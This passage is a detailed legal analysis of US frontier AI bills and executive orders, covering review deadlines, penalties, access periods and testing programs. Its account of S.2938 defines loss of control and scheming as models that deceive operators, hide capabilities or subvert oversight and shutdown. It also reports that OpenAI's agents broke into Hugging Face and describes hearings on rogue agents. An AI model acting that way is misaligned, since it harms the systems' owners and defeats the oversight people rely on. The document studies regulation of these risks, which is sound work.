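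The gap matters most for published weights. A prohibition on day 90 could still require a developer to cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it could not recall copies of the weights that others had already downloaded.

The Secretary of Commerce could close the gap without new legislation. Section 8(e) allows regulations that set timelines for the duties in section 8, which include notifying the office. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would leave enough time for a full review and the five-day notice, as long as the office accepted the developer's notice immediately. The Secretary could also set a shorter period or issue no rule. Section 8(e) does not cover the 90-day limit, which is in section 5, so the Secretary could not use it to give reviewers more time. A developer that broke a notice rule would risk fines but not prison.

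A developer that sent no notice would also avoid the prohibition, at least at first, because the Under Secretary can open a review only after receiving a notice. The government would have to fine the company or ask a court to enforce the duty to notify.

### What a missed deadline would mean

If the first review was not finished by day 91, the developer would be under no prohibition and could release its model unless a regulation required it to wait. A license applicant whose review was late would have to keep waiting.

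A developer that went ahead after 90 days without a decision would take some risk, because the Under Secretary could probably still prohibit the model. The Under Secretary is instructed to finish within 90 days, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Labor Department had not lost its power to act by missing a similar 120-day deadline.

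The five-day limit is different because the bill makes timely notice a condition of the power to prohibit. An Under Secretary who found a model dangerous but told the developer on the sixth day would probably lose that power. Congress may not have intended this, but the drafting makes a clerical delay matter more than a slow investigation. The limit gives developers little protection, since the five days begin only when the office has finished its work, and the office decides when that is.

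After a refusal, the prohibition stays in force during a rereview or an appeal, even if the Under Secretary or the Secretary takes longer than 90 days. The developer's remedy would be to sue for unreasonable delay under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Whether a court could review a refusal

S.5616 neither provides for judicial review nor bars it, so the Administrative Procedure Act would govern. A department head would make the final decision, so the exemption for presidential decisions would not apply. In this respect the review differs from the foreign investment committee's process, which largely excludes the courts.

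A refused developer might be able to sue without first appealing to the Secretary. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that someone suing under the Administrative Procedure Act can skip an internal appeal unless a statute requires it, or an agency rule requires it and suspends the decision during the appeal. The appeal in S.5616 is optional, so the developer could probably sue as soon as the Under Secretary prohibited its model, on day 95 or earlier. If it asked for a rereview instead, it would usually have to wait for the result before suing, because courts don't treat a decision as final while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider it.

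The government could respond that the bill gives judges no standard to apply. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review a CIA dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act because the law let the director dismiss employees whenever he thought it advisable. The Secretary's power to change a determination "as the Secretary considers appropriate" is similarly broad. But the Under Secretary must make a finding about specific risks after a review that uses written rubrics, and a judge could check whether the official had followed them. A developer would therefore do better to challenge the original finding than the Secretary's refusal to overturn it.

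Winning a court challenge to a prohibition would still be hard, since judges defer to agencies on national security and technical predictions. But a stay would let a developer under S.5616 release its model that day, while it does little for an applicant refused a license.

### Penalties, money and staff

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who violated the Act or a regulation under it, knowingly or not, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that left its model on the market for 95 days without the required notice could owe $95 million. The fines would also apply to the bill's rules for other businesses, such as requirements that cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips check the identity of foreign customers and that owners of the largest data centers report their locations.

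The bill authorizes $50 million for the office but doesn't state how many years the money should cover. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Spread over five years, $50 million would come to $10 million a year for all of the office's duties.

The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help the office compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. This limit doesn't apply to total staff, and the special hires don't have to be technical experts, although the office as a whole must have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described the special hires more narrowly, as a team of 50 technical experts who would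 review models. Each of the eight partner agencies would also have to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

### Reception and fate

The Center for AI Policy, which had published its own much stricter licensing bill eight months earlier, welcomed S.5616. The center's Jason Green-Lowe said the bill would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation, and he counted the 90-day deadline and the presumption of approval among its business-friendly features. The sponsors had announced that presumption but had not written it into the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress.

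Neither group expected the bill to pass. Romney gave his *Farewell to the Senate* (2024) on December 4 and introduced the bill on December 19, fifteen days before that Congress ended. He said he hoped it would be a starting point for discussion in Congress and the incoming administration. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and the page on FYI's science-policy tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after its introduction.

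According to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, earlier drafts of President Trump's June 2026 executive order also set a 90-day period, during which the government would have had access to certain frontier models before release. The signed order cut the period to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance.

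## Compulsory evaluation without a pass mark: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S.2938, on September 29, 2025. It would require the developers of the largest models to take part in a government testing program, and would forbid them to release a model while they were not taking part. Nobody would pass or fail a model, whereas S.5616 would have given an official 90 days to decide whether to forbid a release. The Energy Department would use the test results to advise Congress on permanent rules.

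Most of the bill is clear, but it leaves open whether a developer can release a model before the testers have finished with it.

### Who must take part, and what they must hand over

S.2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Both houses must pass the resolution and the president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto, as with any amendment to the Act.

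A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes taking steps to start a training run, so a company's duties could begin months before it had a model to release.

A developer must participate in the program and, on request, give the Secretary the materials that the program needs. These may include the model's code, training data, weights, architecture and "interface engine", which is probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

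Because the bill requires developers to submit information only "on request," they would not have to notify the Department that they have a model or file anything at a set point before release. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, described developers as having to submit product information before deploying, but the bill would require this only if the Department had asked.

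Section 4(b) prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system unless they are complying with both duties. Deployment has its usual meaning and includes open-source release. The ban depends on a developer's conduct as a whole, so a developer that withheld the training data for one model could not lawfully release another.

The fine for breaking either the duties or the ban is at least $1 million a day with no upper limit, whereas under S.5616 $1 million a day was the maximum. A developer that refused to take part for 30 days would owe at least $30 million even if it released nothing. The bill has no prison terms, and it does not specify who would impose the fine or whether an innocent mistake would be a defense.

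### What the testers would look for

The program would collect data on the likelihood that a model causes an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, weaponization by an adversary of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as well as attempts at any of these.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

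- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last item requires harm. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has acted contrary to its instructions, so it falls into the same category as a model that disables its own off switch. Scheming is narrower, covering only behavior to deceive designers or operators, such as hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown.

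The loss-of-control definition could not serve as a pass mark, because nearly every model sometimes disobeys an instruction. The definition is less of a problem in a bill that only gathers data, since testers can record how often a model disobeys and how serious the results are. But if the Department gave Congress a single figure for the likelihood of loss of control, that figure could reflect ignored formatting requests as easily as sabotage.

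The range of risks is almost the reverse of that in S.5616, which covered CBRN and cyber threats but not loss of control. S.2938 does not name biological or chemical weapons but covers them under weaponization. That category concerns foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government, so a lone poisoner with no political aim might fall outside it. The labor-market item is hard to evaluate before release because tests can show which tasks a model performs well, but not how employers will respond.

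The government would run the tests itself, whereas S.5616 relied on results from the developer. A company would therefore gain nothing by testing its own model carelessly. The program's red teams, who simulate attacks on a system, would have skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. Their jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, would have to be at least as strong as those the Department expected in the real world. Outside assessors would take part where feasible. Each developer would then get a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures.

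### What the bill leaves out

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to establish the program, but the bill sets no deadline for testing a particular model or delivering the report. It also sets no standard for an acceptable result and, unlike S.5616, provides no baseline for comparison.

The Act also would not let the Secretary refuse, delay or restrict a release because of test results. The program would recommend containment and mitigation measures, but developers would not have to adopt them. A developer whose report described severe risks could publish the model's weights the same day, provided it was still meeting its two duties under the Act.

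The bill also provides no appeal, and a report without legal consequences would give a developer little to challenge in court. But a developer that the Department declared out of compliance could cite *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), in which the Supreme Court let landowners challenge a compliance order immediately, rather than wait for the government to sue while potential daily fines mounted.

The bill provides no certificate of compliance, so a developer trying to comply could not get binding confirmation that it had done enough. Because the minimum fine would be $1 million a day, its lawyers would probably want at least a letter from the Department before a release.

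### Whether testing must finish before release

The ban's effect on a release date depends on what it means to "participate in the program".

Participation might mean only enrolling, cooperating with testers and answering requests for materials. Several parts of the bill support this reading. Section 4 lists the materials a developer must provide but does not mention results. Section 5 directs the program to "offer" testing, which is an odd word if every developer must complete it. The stated purpose is to give Congress data. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive post that gives only its author's views, describes the scheme as "disclosure before deployment".

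Alternatively, a developer might not count as having participated in a testing program until the testing was finished. Otherwise it could hand over its weights one day and publish them the next, which would make the ban fairly ineffective as a safety measure. Chris MacKenzie wrote in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit systems for testing before deployment. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had shown compliance.

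The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step. Even if testing had to finish before deployment, a bad result would not keep a model off the market. Some reports described the bill differently. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deployment until a model met the bill's safety criteria, and fines for operating without "government clearance". The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote of submission to the Energy Department for "testing and approval".

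Suppose that a developer has a model ready on the day the bill becomes law, day 0. The Energy Department opens the program on day 90, the last day allowed, and then needs 45 days to test the model. (The bill has no figure for this, so 45 is only an illustration.)

If the Act requires only participation, the developer could release the model on day 0, because there would be no program to join yet and the Department would not have requested anything. It would enroll on day 90 and hand over its materials when the Department requested them. A cautious developer might wait to release the model until it enrolls on day 90. If testing must finish before release, the earliest release date would be day 135. The table shows how delays in the program would change the release date.

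| What happens after day 0 | Release date if taking part is enough | Release date if testing must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Program opens on day 90 and tests the model for 45 days | Day 0, or day 90 for a cautious developer | Day 135 |
| Program opens on day 90, but the model waits 60 days for testers | Unchanged | Day 195 |
| Program opens on day 90 and never gets to the model | Unchanged | None |
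| Tests end on day 135 and find severe risks | Unchanged | Day 135 |

If a developer released on day 0 and a court later decided that testing had to finish first, the minimum fine for 135 days would be $135 million. The developer would have a good defense for the first 90 days, because it could not have joined a program that did not yet exist, but the remaining 45 days would still carry a minimum fine of $45 million.

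The developer in the third row would have little recourse. The bill has no deemed-approval rule, and a lawsuit over delay would be weak because the Department only has to "offer" testing and has no deadline for any particular model. Although the bill includes no power to refuse a model, it could therefore delay one longer than S.5616, which left the developer free to release if the review was late.

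The participation-only interpretation fits the wording better. A requirement to finish testing might also force developers to withdraw models already on sale until testing was complete, because the bill counts selling or providing access as deployment and has no exemption for earlier releases. Congress would probably have mentioned so drastic a result. But the Department could still take the stricter view in its letters to developers, and few companies would want to challenge it in court. The bill gives the Secretary no general power to settle the question by regulation, and judges would decide it without deferring to the Department.

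### The permanent plan, nationalization and the sunset

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. If the program opened on day 90, that would leave 270 days to hire testers, examine models and draw conclusions. The Secretary would then update the plan at least once a year.

The plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, all informed by the test data. MIRI's summary lists licensing as something the recommendation can include, but the bill requires the plan to recommend it, so a Secretary who concluded from the tests that licensing was a bad idea would have difficulty complying. The plan must also outline proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether Congress should create a new office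 or agency. None of this would bind developers until Congress passed another law, and the bill does not require Congress to vote on the plan.

Another clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause authorizes proposals and would not let the Department take over a company. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and can potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control. This definition is less demanding than the word suggests, because a system that only equaled people at most tasks could meet the second condition.

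The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause covers the program but does not mention the deployment ban, so the bill, read literally, would then require developers to participate in a program that no longer existed. A court would almost certainly treat that duty as having lapsed too.

### How sponsors, supporters and critics described the bill

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to gather information. Hawley said testing and oversight would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market and said a federal body would watch for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill as bipartisan support for rules that protect the public. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil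 AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted it with the White House's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

Patrick Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on his chemical-security blog, accepted that the bill gave the Energy Department no power to oversee developers. But he argued that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties made it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one, and noted that nothing in the bill would prohibit the Department from regulating.

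That last point is weak, since a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and a bill's silence does not grant it. He argues more convincingly that a company unsure whether it was complying would take the Department's suggestions seriously, even where the bill made them optional. The compulsory recommendation on licensing also suggests that the sponsors had more regulation in mind.

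Coyle also objected that the bill would not stop the Department from sharing developers' information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. Other laws would provide some protection, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and properly classified material, and federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. But S.2938 would not itself limit sharing between agencies, which could matter to a company that sells to the government.

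Supporters also found gaps. The MIRI post described the lack of required disclosure before training or internal use as a shortcoming. The deployment ban does apply only to outside access, but the definition of a developer covers a company that is starting a training run, so the Department could request materials from it then. However, the bill does not require the company to tell the Department that training has begun. The post also said the permanent plan should deal with AI development abroad.

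Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cited Daniel Ho of Stanford, who has argued that lawmakers should pair testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. S.2938 defines adverse incidents in detail but does not require developers to report them.

### Reuse in Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) included the program in her much larger TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It was section 9 of a December 2025 outline, her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It became Title VI, "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems", in the March 2026 discussion draft, the US Senate's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. Title VI copies S.2938 almost word for word, including the phrase "interface engine", and still has no pass mark or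 testing deadline.

Two of the changes could affect when a developer may release a model. Senator Blackburn's draft omits the opening section on the program's purposes. That section supports the argument that taking part is enough, because it describes the program as a source of evidence for Congress. Her office's summary of the March draft also prohibits deployment "until the developer has complied with program requirements", while the legislative text prohibits it "unless that person is in compliance". "Until" suggests a process the developer has to complete. Only the legislative text would have legal force, but a court might look at the summary if it found the text ambiguous.

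The draft would also take effect 180 days after enactment except where it provides otherwise, while the program is due within 90 days. If the 90-day deadline counts as an exception, the program could open about three months before developers had to join it. The developer in the example could then release its model on day 0 under either interpretation, although the Department might not have finished testing it by day 180, when the ban began. If the deadline does not count as an exception, the Department would have to meet it before the law took effect, which makes little sense. The draft also replaces S.2938's definition of artificial intelligence with the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which seems unlikely to affect which frontier models the draft covers.

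The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected that the draft gave the Energy Department 90 days and no new money to build a program that CAISI, which the same draft would write into law, was better placed to run. It also said that tying deployment to disclosure reopened a debate that CAISI's voluntary testing had settled, with the government declining to become an "FDA for AI models". That comparison goes too far, because the Energy Department could not refuse a model the way the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug.

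The foundation's security argument is harder to answer. A frontier model's weights may represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and foreign governments want them. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions at the Department between 2010 and 2014. It also cited the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which Russian intelligence got into the Department's business networks, and a July 2025 breach at a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. On the other hand, the Department's national laboratories are used to handling secrets, and the bill does not require the Department to request every model's weights. But neither version of the bill sets security standards for the weights the Department does receive.

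### Hawley's push in September 2026

The bill got new attention after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on September 10. Five days later, he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S.2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax.

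Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, after companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". According to Alex LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption and the idea that they should write their own regulations. His main proposal that day, however, was a new bill with Senator Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) to make developers liable when their agents hack into systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Blumenthal was the one who urged support for the Energy Department program, while most Republicans on the panel other than Hawley stressed staying ahead of China.

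## Fixed access periods of 21, 30 and 45 days

S.2938 would require testing without limiting how long it could take. Under a fixed access period, by contrast, testers get a set number of days, after which the developer may release the model regardless of what they found.

Testing a model before release can improve cybersecurity even if it cannot stop the release. If testers discover that a new model can break into a common piece of software, they can warn the software's maker, who can fix the flaw before criminals get hold of the model. Early access is less useful against biological weapons, since nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in three weeks. In that case, it would mostly give officials a warning and a chance to persuade the developer to wait.

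### Executive Order 14409

The current federal access period is voluntary. President Trump created it on June 2, 2026, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack and to design a framework for developers to volunteer their models for examination. It also directed the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches, where an early warning would be most useful.

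The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order has no compute threshold. The decision depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so a company could offer only three days. The period ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer could give its model to the government on March 1, to trusted partners on March 31 and to everyone else on May 1, two months after the government got it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the 30 days as running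 up to the planned release, without distinguishing release to partners from release to the public.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the length of the access period as a compromise between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 days that some industry officials wanted. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose model leaked while the government had it would have to rely on its agreement with the agencies or on other law.

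On June 24, before the framework existed, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to join them. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to the news site Semafor, which expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way.

The White House has kept the framework private. It briefed companies on August 4, and three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of the framework's contents. The government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would share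 the review. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

LaCasse reported that more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right had asked the administration to release information about the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered and who had seen it. While the framework is secret, a developer that was not at the August briefing has to decide whether to take part without having read the terms, and outsiders cannot check how long the government had a particular model.

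The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. It acknowledges that another assessor would add time, but argues that the delay would be manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts.

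Under the order, a developer that disagrees with the NSA's classification can decline to take part without penalty. It could also release its model on day 10 of the access period. Conner's phrase "de facto" licensing suggests that developers may have less choice in practice, particularly since the leading companies signed safety commitments at the White House in September.

### S.5061: 21 days for the NSA

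The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S.5061, would make this voluntary access mandatory. Senator Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, announced the bill in July. It would require companies to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce.

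Sen. Mark Warner's office described the bill as establishing "a mandatory secure testing environment" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), but the bill's text makes only access mandatory. The NSA does not have to test any particular model, and the company does not have to wait for a test to finish or follow the testers' advice. King & Spalding noted that the bill has no rule for a test still unfinished after 21 days and no procedure for disputes over the results. A rule for unfinished tests is hardly necessary, because a company that gave access on time has already met its duty. The lack of a dispute procedure could do more harm, because other federal agencies can use the same test facility and a mistaken finding might spread among them.

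The NSA director would share "relevant guidance" rather than issue a verdict, and the company could choose whether to act on it. The guidance would cover threats to the model's security and foreign actors who might use the model for hacking, weapons or surveillance. It would not have to cover American criminals or a model that evades its developer's control.

The bill would also open the NSA's test facility to companies that run critical infrastructure, and to the firms that build their information systems, so they could see before a new model's release how it might affect those systems. This is a sensible use of an access period, but the firms that sell software to power companies and banks include Microsoft, which develops AI models itself. To protect proprietary information, the bill limits what researchers may publish, but it does not exclude competitors from the tests.

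### Deciding which models the bill covers

S.5061 covers a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. Because the bill has no compute threshold, it would include models with dangerous skills that were trained with too little compute to meet a threshold of 10^26 operations.

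The drawback is that a developer may not know what someone else could modify its model to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used similar language but covered models that could be "easily modified" to reach the dangerous level. Warner's bill omits "easily", so a great many large models might qualify with enough further training.

An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop evaluations that make the definition more specific. The Commerce Department would have 90 days from enactment to establish the board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside it, including experts affiliated with AI developers. Members could not vote on decisions that would directly benefit their employers.

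The Board would have until day 120 to hold its first meeting and adopt bylaws, and would then set its own timetable. The access duty has no starting date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. For at least four months, and probably much longer, each company would have to decide from one sentence of the statute whether it must give the NSA access to its weights.

The bill would also require NIST to open a public registry of frontier models by day 90. A company must register a covered model before releasing it, but may challenge whether it has to, under rules that NIST would write. The bill sets no deadline for deciding a challenge and does not specify whether the company must register in the meantime.

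Successfully contesting the duty to register would also help a company with the access duty, because both depend on the same definition. A cautious company would still give the NSA access while the contest was pending, since the bill fines companies for failing to give access but not for failing to register. A company that lost could probably sue, because a final decision that it must register has legal consequences, unlike the NSA's guidance.

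### The penalty that depends on the agency's speed

A company that broke the access rule, by giving access late or not at all, would owe at least $100,000 for each day that a frontier model it controls was available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". The fine does not match the violation, because its size depends on when the NSA sends its guidance, and the agency has no deadline for sending it.

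Suppose that a company gives access 20 days before release, which is one day late.

| When the NSA sends guidance | Days on the market without it | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after getting access | 0 | None |
| 60 days after | 40 | $4 million |
| 200 days after | 180 | $18 million |
| Never | No end | Grows by $100,000 a day |

A company could face a smaller fine for a worse violation. If a company gave access only one day before release and the NSA sent guidance ten days after getting the model, the minimum fine would be $900,000. A company that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if it never received guidance, because it broke no rule.

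The clause may rest on the assumption that guidance is the last step in testing, so that a model without it is untested. But the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to finish testing or send guidance. The NSA could limit the damage by promptly sending every company a short note, since the bill sets no minimum content. A court might also hesitate to impose a large fine for a delay the government caused. Congress could fix the clause by counting the days by which access was late, or by giving the agency a deadline.

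The clause is also unclear about which models the count includes. It refers to "a" frontier model that the company controls, so on a literal reading the count might include the company's other models, including ones released before the law existed. A judge would probably limit the count to the model that the company handed over late, but the text contains no such limit.

Before suing, the Attorney General would have to notify the company and allow it seven calendar days to comply. To comply, the company would have to show that it has given the NSA access and withdrawn the model from the market. For a popular product, the withdrawal could cost far more than $100,000 a day. If a company received its notice on July 20 and complied on July 27, it would presumably have to wait another 21 days, until August 17, before reintroducing the model. A filing one day late could therefore leave customers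 without the model for three weeks.

A developer that had published its weights could not use this remedy, because it cannot withdraw copies that other people hold. But it could argue that it no longer "controls" those copies and that the daily count had stopped. The bill would then treat open models inconsistently, with an unusually harsh clause followed by an unusually lenient one.

### Warner's 45-day bill

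Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would lengthen the access period to 45 days and create an AI Safety Board. A model handed over on March 1 could go on sale on April 15, compared with March 22 under S.5061.

The Board's authority would matter more to a developer than the extra 24 days. If the Board could only give advice, the bill would be S.5061 with a longer wait. If the Board could hold a model back, the bill would be closer to S.5616, and a developer would need to know what standard the Board applied. Under the default rules, a developer could go to court to challenge an order holding back a model, but not to challenge advice.

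Senator Cruz blocked Warner's request for unanimous consent on September 29. Belmore reported that the Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

Cruz had a tactical reason to object, whatever he thought of the bill's contents. Passing it would have weakened his position in the talks with Klobuchar and Thune on a separate bill, and unanimous consent would have skipped the debate in which he could have offered amendments. The talks were not going well. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. This tactical explanation is inferred from the timing, and Cruz may simply have opposed compulsory access. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing.

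### OpenAI's plan for a missed deadline

OpenAI announced its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on June 3, the day after Trump signed his order. Like an access period, the plan would let a developer release its model once the time allowed for CAISI's compulsory evaluation ran out, even if CAISI had not finished.

S.5061 would only require the NSA to receive a model, while the plan would require CAISI to examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and the resulting risk of the system as the public would use it. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, a question that S.5061 leaves open. Under the plan, developers could share a model with independent testers before or during CAISI's review.

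A developer could still lose federal sales if CAISI missed the deadline. Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, although it does not connect this proposal to the deadline. Under that rule, the developer could sell its model to everyone except federal agencies, unless another recognized evaluator had examined it. That would give the developer some reason to let CAISI finish.

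Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan provision by provision in a markup that shares its title. Her main objection is that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. When the agency is overloaded, developers may release models without a finished evaluation. She argues that this reverses the usual logic of precaution, since a model reaches the public because the regulator is too busy.

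Suppose that CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, that each evaluation takes 30 days, and that the legal limit is 45 days. Three developers submit models on the same day. CAISI finishes the first evaluation on day 30, is halfway through the second on day 45, and has not started the third. The second and third developers may then release their models without a finished evaluation. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore benefit from submitting when the queue was longest.

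Khan suggests either funding CAISI enough to keep pace or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. In the illustration, a 30-day extension would move the limit to day 75, which is long enough for the second model but not the third. An extension would help with a short queue but do little if the agency is permanently understaffed.

She estimates that the House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the main constraint would be the cost of hiring experts whom the industry also wants. She notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could conduct the assessments itself. This makes the capacity problem look solvable, although she accepts that the number of assessments could grow as developers make more versions of their models.

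OpenAI's plan would partly address a lack of testing capacity by starting compulsory evaluation only once CAISI had the staff and equipment. But an agency that was ready in one year could lose staff in the next, or receive several models in the same week. The better defense of automatic release is that someone has to bear the consequences when Congress underfunds the testers. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, developers would bear them, and a hostile Congress could halt the industry by cutting the testers' budget. Under OpenAI's plan, the public would bear them. Khan sees some value in not letting a single government censor block a release, but she objects that publishing a warning does not stop the release and that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

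Others were kinder. thezvi wrote that the plan greatly exceeded his expectations, while cautioning that the details of implementation would matter a lot.

### Deemed approval

OpenAI's missed-deadline rule differs from a deemed-approval rule, which makes sense only where an agency can refuse permission. Congress wrote a deemed-approval rule into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. When a phone company asks the Federal Communications Commission to stop applying a rule to it, the request counts as granted unless the Commission denies it within a year, which the Commission can extend by 90 days. In 2006 the commissioners split two to two on a request from Verizon, and the request was granted when the time ran out.

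An access period involves no permission, so there is nothing for silence to grant.

| Scheme | Testers finish and find severe danger | Time runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer may release | Developer may release |
| S.5061 | Developer may release, and may ignore the guidance | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's plan | Developer may release, but must publish the findings and its response | Developer may release without penalty |
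| License with deemed approval | Agency can refuse, and the developer may not release | Developer may release, and holds an approval |

An access period resembles the waiting period for large mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the merging companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. The end of the wait is not an approval, and the government can still sue to undo the merger years later. Officials can extend the merger wait by demanding more information, but no such power appears in S.5061 or Trump's order.

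Whether an agency's silence counts as approval could matter if something later went wrong. A developer with a deemed approval could tell a court that its model had been lawful under a federal license, and the agency would have to follow any revocation procedure the law required to withdraw that license. A developer that had only waited out 21 days could claim neither advantage.

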